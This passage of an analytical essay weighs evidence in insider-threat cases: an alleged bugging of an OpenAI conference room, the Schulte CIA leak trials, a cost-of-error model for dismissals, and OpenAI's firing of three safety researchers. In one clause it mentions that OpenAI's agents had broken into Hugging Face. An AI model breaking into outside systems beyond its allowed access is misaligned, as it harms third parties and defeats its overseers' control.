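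After finding the recorder, staff put a camera in the room. On 5 October it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. This is strong evidence, because someone who knew nothing about the recorder would have little reason to look there. It would be weaker if he had heard about the discovery and was just curious, so his lawyers may want to know who had been told.

The same day, he left a bag in a printer room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a second board of the same make. The next day he collected the bag and sent the company a list of stolen items, including cash, headphones and a power bank. The part of the list that Gioino quotes does not mention the board, which staff had removed. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* reports that the model costs $24 on Amazon, so a similar board is weaker evidence than the matching number.

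#### Dismissal and arrest

OpenAI kept Alfozan on staff when it first suspected him. It coordinated the timing of his dismissal with federal investigators and fired him on the day of his arrest, according to The Free Press Journal's *FBI Director Kash Patel Says Protecting American SI Innovation Is 'Critically Important'*. Most accounts give that date as 9 October, though The National (2026) gives the 8th. The delay allowed the new camera to record him and avoided warning him, as Twitter had warned Alzabarah. It also left a suspected eavesdropper with a working badge for several more days, a risk the company could reduce by watching the room.

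As a private employer, OpenAI could search a bag left on its premises without a warrant. If the FBI had asked for the search, though, the constitutional limits on police searches might apply, and the defence could try to have the second board excluded as evidence. The accounts of the affidavit do not describe such a request.

The judge who approved the charge needed only probable cause, and so did the grand jury that indicted Alfozan on 27 October. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) notes that the indictment covers only interception, not theft of trade secrets or economic espionage. The matching device number and the footage seem to establish probable cause easily. They may also persuade a trial jury, but it will hear the defence's explanations, which a grand jury normally does not.

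#### Who did it, and why

Senior officials spoke of foreign threats within days of the arrest. FBI director Kash Patel called protecting such technology one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities". Attorney General Todd Blanche described an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications", according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. But Constantin pointed out that the complaint did not allege that any foreign government had directed the arrested employee.

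Prosecutors in the OpenAI case must show that the Saudi engineer intentionally intercepted a private conversation, or tried to, but they do not need to prove a motive. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that they argued in a filing on 18 October that his conduct was criminal whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both. But they also relied on his Saudi connections to argue that he would flee.

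| Evidence | Who placed the recorder | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Device number in the chatbot prompts | Links a family account to that device | Almost nothing |
| Footage of him behind the television | Suggests he knew about it | Almost nothing |
| Audio files sorted and renamed on his computer | Supports the case that he made recordings | Suggests he meant to use them, but not for whom |
| Messages with a member of the Saudi royal family | Very little | Could suggest state interest, or a job offer |
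| One-way tickets to Saudi Arabia | Very little | Could suggest flight, or a family visit |

The messages show how easy it is to confuse the two questions. Prosecutors say that the royal repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan to an AI venture in Saudi Arabia, and that Alfozan replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares had vested. This could be the start of spying, but many engineers have similar conversations about jobs.

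The plane tickets are ambiguous evidence too. His lawyers say he bought them more than two weeks before the alleged installation so the family could spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, according to KSAT's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). He also had a US citizenship interview scheduled for November. But his wife and son flew out the day after his arrest on new tickets, which prosecutors say a Saudi military official paid for.

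On 19 October Judge Alex Tse refused to release him, finding a significant risk that he would not return to court. The government needs to show such a risk only on the balance of probabilities, and the ruling was not a finding about the recorder. In mid-November prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

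Tse released Alfozan on bail after a hearing on 24 November, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The conditions included a $1 million bond, a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew, according to Hindustan Times. Three friends guaranteed half of the bond. The judge declined to keep Alfozan in jail on a suspicion of spying that prosecutors could not yet support. The decision did not clear him of spying, since nobody had charged him with it.

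Judges had to separate the same two questions in the cases of Wen Ho Lee and Linwei Ding. *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Ding's theft conviction stood even though he was acquitted on the espionage charges.

#### The 540 recordings

Prosecutor Nick Parker told the court at the bail hearing that one of Alfozan's devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them from OpenAI meetings, The Times of Israel reports. A filing the day before had described audio files on his computer and computer-generated transcripts, "meticulously categorised by date", according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). He also appeared to have uploaded some of them to Dropbox. On his phone, agents found a photograph of a confidential document that seemed to set out terms for a partnership between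 OpenAI and another company.

The recordings matter because OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any files from the memory card in the hidden device. But prosecutors say the OpenAI recordings were made throughout September, and the device's software was compiled only on the 28th. Many of the recordings must therefore have been made with earlier software on the same board, or with another device, such as a phone or a different board.

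It also matters whether Alfozan was in the meetings. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows a person to record a conversation they take part in, unless they do so to commit a crime or another legal wrong. California law usually requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, but the federal charge does not depend on California's rule. Recordings of dozens of his own team's meetings could show a habit of secret recording without proving the charge, while recordings of executive meetings he did not attend would be very damaging. Press accounts do not describe who was present.

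Parker also said there was trade-secret material on the computer. This doesn't contradict prosecutors' statement a week earlier that they knew of no theft, because an engineer may have confidential material for his work. To prove theft of trade secrets, prosecutors would have to show that Alfozan meant to use the material for someone else's economic benefit and knew this would harm OpenAI. The law presumes him innocent, and his lawyer, David Rizk, expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory". The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for more time.

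### Joshua Schulte's two trials

Two juries heard much of the same log evidence against Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, and reached different results. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the agency's hacking tools. Prosecutors said Schulte had stolen them on 20 April 2016, after a feud with a colleague and a dispute with managers who had taken away some of his administrator rights.

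According to the prosecution, he could still get into the server that hosted the programmers' shared pages. That evening he used it to restore the system to a copy saved four days earlier, before the managers had changed his access. About an hour later he put the system back as it had been, which erased what had happened during that hour, and then deleted log files. Forensic examiners found that someone had opened a backup file from 3 March during the same hour. The material on WikiLeaks matched that backup.

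These traces pointed to Schulte much more specifically than his place on an access list did. A programmer who restored an old copy of a system to fix a fault would have little reason to undo the restoration an hour later and delete the logs. But no record showed the backup moving to a portable drive or Schulte sending it to WikiLeaks. Prosecutors asked jurors to infer both, partly from his buying storage equipment and wiping computers at home.

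His lawyers argued that many other people could have taken the files. CIA staff had shared administrator passwords, and the agency's review found poor control of removable drives and too little monitoring to establish exactly what had been taken. The defence also pointed to a colleague, known in court as Michael, whom the CIA had put on leave over doubts about his cooperation with the investigation.

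In March 2020 the first jury convicted Schulte of lying to the FBI and of contempt of court, but could not agree on the eight main counts. A federal jury has to be unanimous, so the deadlock shows only that at least one juror was not convinced. At the second trial Schulte represented himself and again argued that others had had access. In July 2022 that jury convicted him on all nine counts. A judge sentenced him to 40 years in February 2024, for the leak and for separate offences involving child sexual abuse images.

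It is hard to know what made the difference. The prosecutors may have explained the technical evidence more clearly the second time, or the jurors may have weighed it differently. Reasonable doubt is a matter of judgment, so a case can be close even when investigators have reconstructed a suspect's actions to the minute. An employer with similar logs would have had ample grounds to suspend him in 2016, but the CIA appears not to have noticed the theft then. The agency admitted in its review that it might still not have known about the theft if the thief had given the files to a foreign state and nobody had published them.

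### The cost of a mistake

The required certainty should depend on the harm of each possible mistake. Let *I* be the harm of acting against an innocent person, and *G* the harm of failing to act against a guilty one. Acting does less harm on average when the probability of guilt is above:

*I* / (*I* + *G*)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the civil standard. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, as the English jurist William Blackstone's ratio suggests, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, which is close to the average answer in McCauliff's survey.

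Suppose an employer estimates that suspending an innocent engineer's access for a week does $10,000 of harm in lost work and distress, and that leaving a thief's access open risks a loss of $500,000. The threshold for suspending access is then about a 2% probability of guilt, so the employer should suspend access for all five people in the chip example. Dismissal would prevent less loss, because the suspension has already removed most of the danger. If dismissing a guilty engineer would prevent only another $100,000 of loss, and dismissing an innocent one would do $1 million of harm, the threshold rises to about 91%. A company that can keep a suspect away from its models therefore has less reason to rush the dismissal.

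These figures are invented, and a company that makes the calculation may leave out harm to someone else. Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the US National Weather Service, suffered such harm. Agents arrested her in October 2014 on charges that included using a colleague's password to download information about US dams and lying about it. Prosecutors dropped the charges five months later, before trial. Her department could still dismiss her without proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it did so in 2016. An employment judge ordered her reinstatement in 2018, and the government agreed in 2022 to pay her about $1.8 million.

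An accused person can lose a great deal without being convicted. In July 2021 prosecutors dropped cases against five researchers accused of hiding links to the Chinese military, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. prosecutors move to drop cases against Chinese researchers* (2021). The charges concerned visa applications, not theft. One of the five, the cancer researcher Juan Tang, had not seen her young daughter for more than a year.

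Failing to act can also do great harm, particularly when model weights are at risk. But this mainly justifies measures that stop copying, such as suspending access or blocking outgoing data. Dismissing an employee hastily will not recover a model that has already left the site.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI, and the cost of silence

Eight days before it dismissed Alfozan, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company was looking for the source of a September news report about the design of Astra, one of its models. Its security team asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had sent disappearing messages to an outside researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports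 that the company dismissed them about a week later in simultaneous meetings.

The three deny being the source of the news report, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Door records and file logs could help investigate that leak, but they are of little use in the main dispute, because the researchers openly acknowledge talking to outside safety organisations. They disagree with OpenAI about what they were allowed to share and through which channels.

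OpenAI had brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, to investigate how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Korbak was its main technical contact with METR. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI implied during his exit call that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. The three also say that board members and senior executives knew about their outside contacts.

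OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company has also referred to a "pattern of misconduct", without publishing details. It may have evidence that it cannot describe without revealing the secrets it wants to protect, but in that case outsiders cannot check the claim.

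Settling the dispute would require the policy in force at the time, any approvals the researchers had received, and the information they actually sent. The disappearing messages are weak evidence, because a person leaking secrets might well use them, but so might a researcher who worries about hackers. If 60% of leakers and 30% of honest safety researchers used them, the likelihood ratio would be only two. The deleted messages might also have shown that the researchers had done nothing wrong.

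The researchers could object under the *Cotran* test that they never received a clear account of the alleged misconduct or a proper chance to answer it, but the test would apply only if their contracts limited OpenAI's right to dismiss them. California also protects employees who report certain dangers or illegal acts to the authorities or to a manager. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Conversations with a private evaluator such as METR would not usually be protected, but the researchers' warnings inside the company might be.

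The dismissals may have made other staff more cautious, whatever the three did. Wang feared that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, predicted that staff would speak less freely even if the dismissals were justified. Neither had measured the effect. OpenAI says it still supports open discussion.

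Such caution would also make theft harder to detect. Suppose 20 colleagues could notice that a drive is missing, and each has an independent 10% chance of noticing and reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 88%. If fear of being blamed halves each person's chance to 5%, the overall chance falls to 64%.

The researchers had warned that OpenAI might use their dismissals as a reason to stop working with outside evaluators, but so far it has not. On 16 November it signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. But Apollo Research, also one of the four, cannot publish information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee who wants to report a problem may therefore need to point the evaluator to a record that proves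 it.
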